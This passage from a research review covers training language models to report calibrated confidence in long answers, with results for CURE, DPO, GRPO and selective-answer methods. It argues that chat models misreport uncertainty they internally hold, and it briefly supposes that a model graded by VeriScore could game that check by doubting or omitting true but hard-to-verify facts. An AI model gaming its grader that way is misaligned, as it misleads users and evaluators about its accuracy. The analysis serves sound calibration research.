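| Stated confidence, no training | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| Agreement with fresh samples (LUQ), no training | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| SFT only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

The second row is some of the best evidence for misreporting in long answers. Before any further training, the chat model's samples ranked the sentences almost as well as the trained scores did, but its stated confidence was barely related to factuality. Reinforcement learning and DPO mainly corrected the scale and let the model express in one pass what had taken many samples. The same holds on WildHallu and PopQA, where samples taken before this training reached rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.63. DPO's success also shows that preference training can improve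 calibration if the preferred answer is the one with the right confidence.

This training leaves false sentences in the answers but puts low scores beside them. Zhang and colleagues report that the answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

### Training for accuracy as well

*Think Through Uncertainty* (April 2026) aims for both accuracy and calibration. Its method, CURE, has a chat model reason about a request, list the claims it might make and give each a confidence from 0 to 1. Training has three stages:

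1. SFT teaches the format, using confidences that another model has corrected with VeriScore's verdicts. Reinforcement learning then discourages claims that are irrelevant or impossible to check.
2. DPO pairs each list with a copy that has the same claims but corrected confidences.
3. GRPO rewards each right claim with 0.4 points and charges 0.6 for each wrong one, so a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. The training signal skips the words and numbers that express confidence, to protect what stage 2 taught.

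When answering users, the model can drop claims below a chosen confidence and print the confidence of the others.

With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, CURE raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. L2RF, a method that rewards factuality, detail and relevance but not calibration, reached 47.1%. On LongFact, the share was 74.5% before training, 79.4% with L2RF and 90.2% with CURE. Some of the difference may come from how the claims were counted, since CURE supplied its own list while VeriScore extracted claims from ordinary text. The study has no calibration scores for L2RF, so we can't tell whether factuality training alone left that model more overconfident.

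The calibration results are much less impressive. On biographies, CURE's stated confidence had a higher ECE (0.189) than the original model's token confidence (0.124) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.676 against 0.691). Its Brier score was 0.268, worse than the 0.225 it would have gotten by giving every claim a confidence of 65.9%. On FactBench, a set of prompts from real conversations, CURE improved AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667, but its Brier score was again worse than a constant confidence would have achieved. Its confidences are therefore more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities.

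The study also tested a single reward that combined accuracy and calibration. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were right, so it could easily earn reward by expressing high confidence in everything. Answers also differed in which claims they made, and those differences obscured the smaller signal about confidence. DPO avoids this problem because both answers in a pair contain the same claims.

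### Leaving out what the model doubts

A model can also use its uncertainty to choose what to include in an answer. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) trains reasoning models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer from the reliable steps. For the training data, VeriScore labels each step based on the share of its claims that search results support. GPT-5 rewrites the original answers to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps, and the model trains on the labeled reasoning and rewritten answers together.

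The table compares this training with reinforcement learning that rewards factuality, detail and relevance. Each cell gives average precision and recall on five sets of long-answer prompts.

| Model | Before training | Factuality reward | Reliability labels and selective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% / 79.4% | 60.3% / 78.0% | 70.8% / 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% / 79.9% | 64.9% / 81.1% | 72.5% / 78.8% |
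| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% / 67.7% | 63.0% / 80.6% | 70.4% / 79.0% |

Selective answers raised precision by 7 to 11 points, while the factuality reward raised it by about 2 points at most. Selective answers were also 56% to 63% shorter in the three Qwen3 models whose answer length the study measured. Recall for Qwen3 14B fell by only about one point even though its answers were 61% shorter, but recall gives no credit for correct claims beyond the median number, so a long answer can lose many true details without losing recall. Some of the missing text was probably filler, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

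The model also often misjudges which of its claims are reliable. In biographies by Qwen3 8B, precision rose from 30.7% to 45.6%, but over half of the selected claims still lacked support. Recall fell from 65.2% to 57.9% because the model also left out some correct claims.

CURE and the selective method both use VeriScore to label the training data and to grade the results. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to doubt or omit true facts that are hard to find online. This objection applies less to *LOVEC*. Its GRPO version used a copy of the trained model as the checker during training, and its confidence was still well calibrated when GPT-4o did the checking in the test. Band and colleagues trained with TriviaQA's reference answers and confirmed their main result with human readers.

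### How far does the evidence reach?

For answers of a few words, the case that uncertainty is misreported rather than lost is strong when confidence comes from token probabilities, at least in the open models that Tan and colleagues tested. The case is weaker for sampling confidence, which stays high when a model keeps repeating an invented answer. The model's internal states may still contain signs of doubt about that answer. Yu and colleagues showed that training can bring out more information on average, but they did not show that it can do so for these errors.

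In paragraphs and biographies, chat models clearly have more information about their errors than their wording or stated percentages convey, which supports calling that information misreported. But preference tuning may still have removed some of it, since a base model might have had more. Researchers could test this by applying the projection to the names and dates in a tuned model's biographies, but Tan and colleagues asked only for brief answers. Success on short answers may not carry over to biographies, where an early mistake can make a later false detail look likely to both the base and tuned models.
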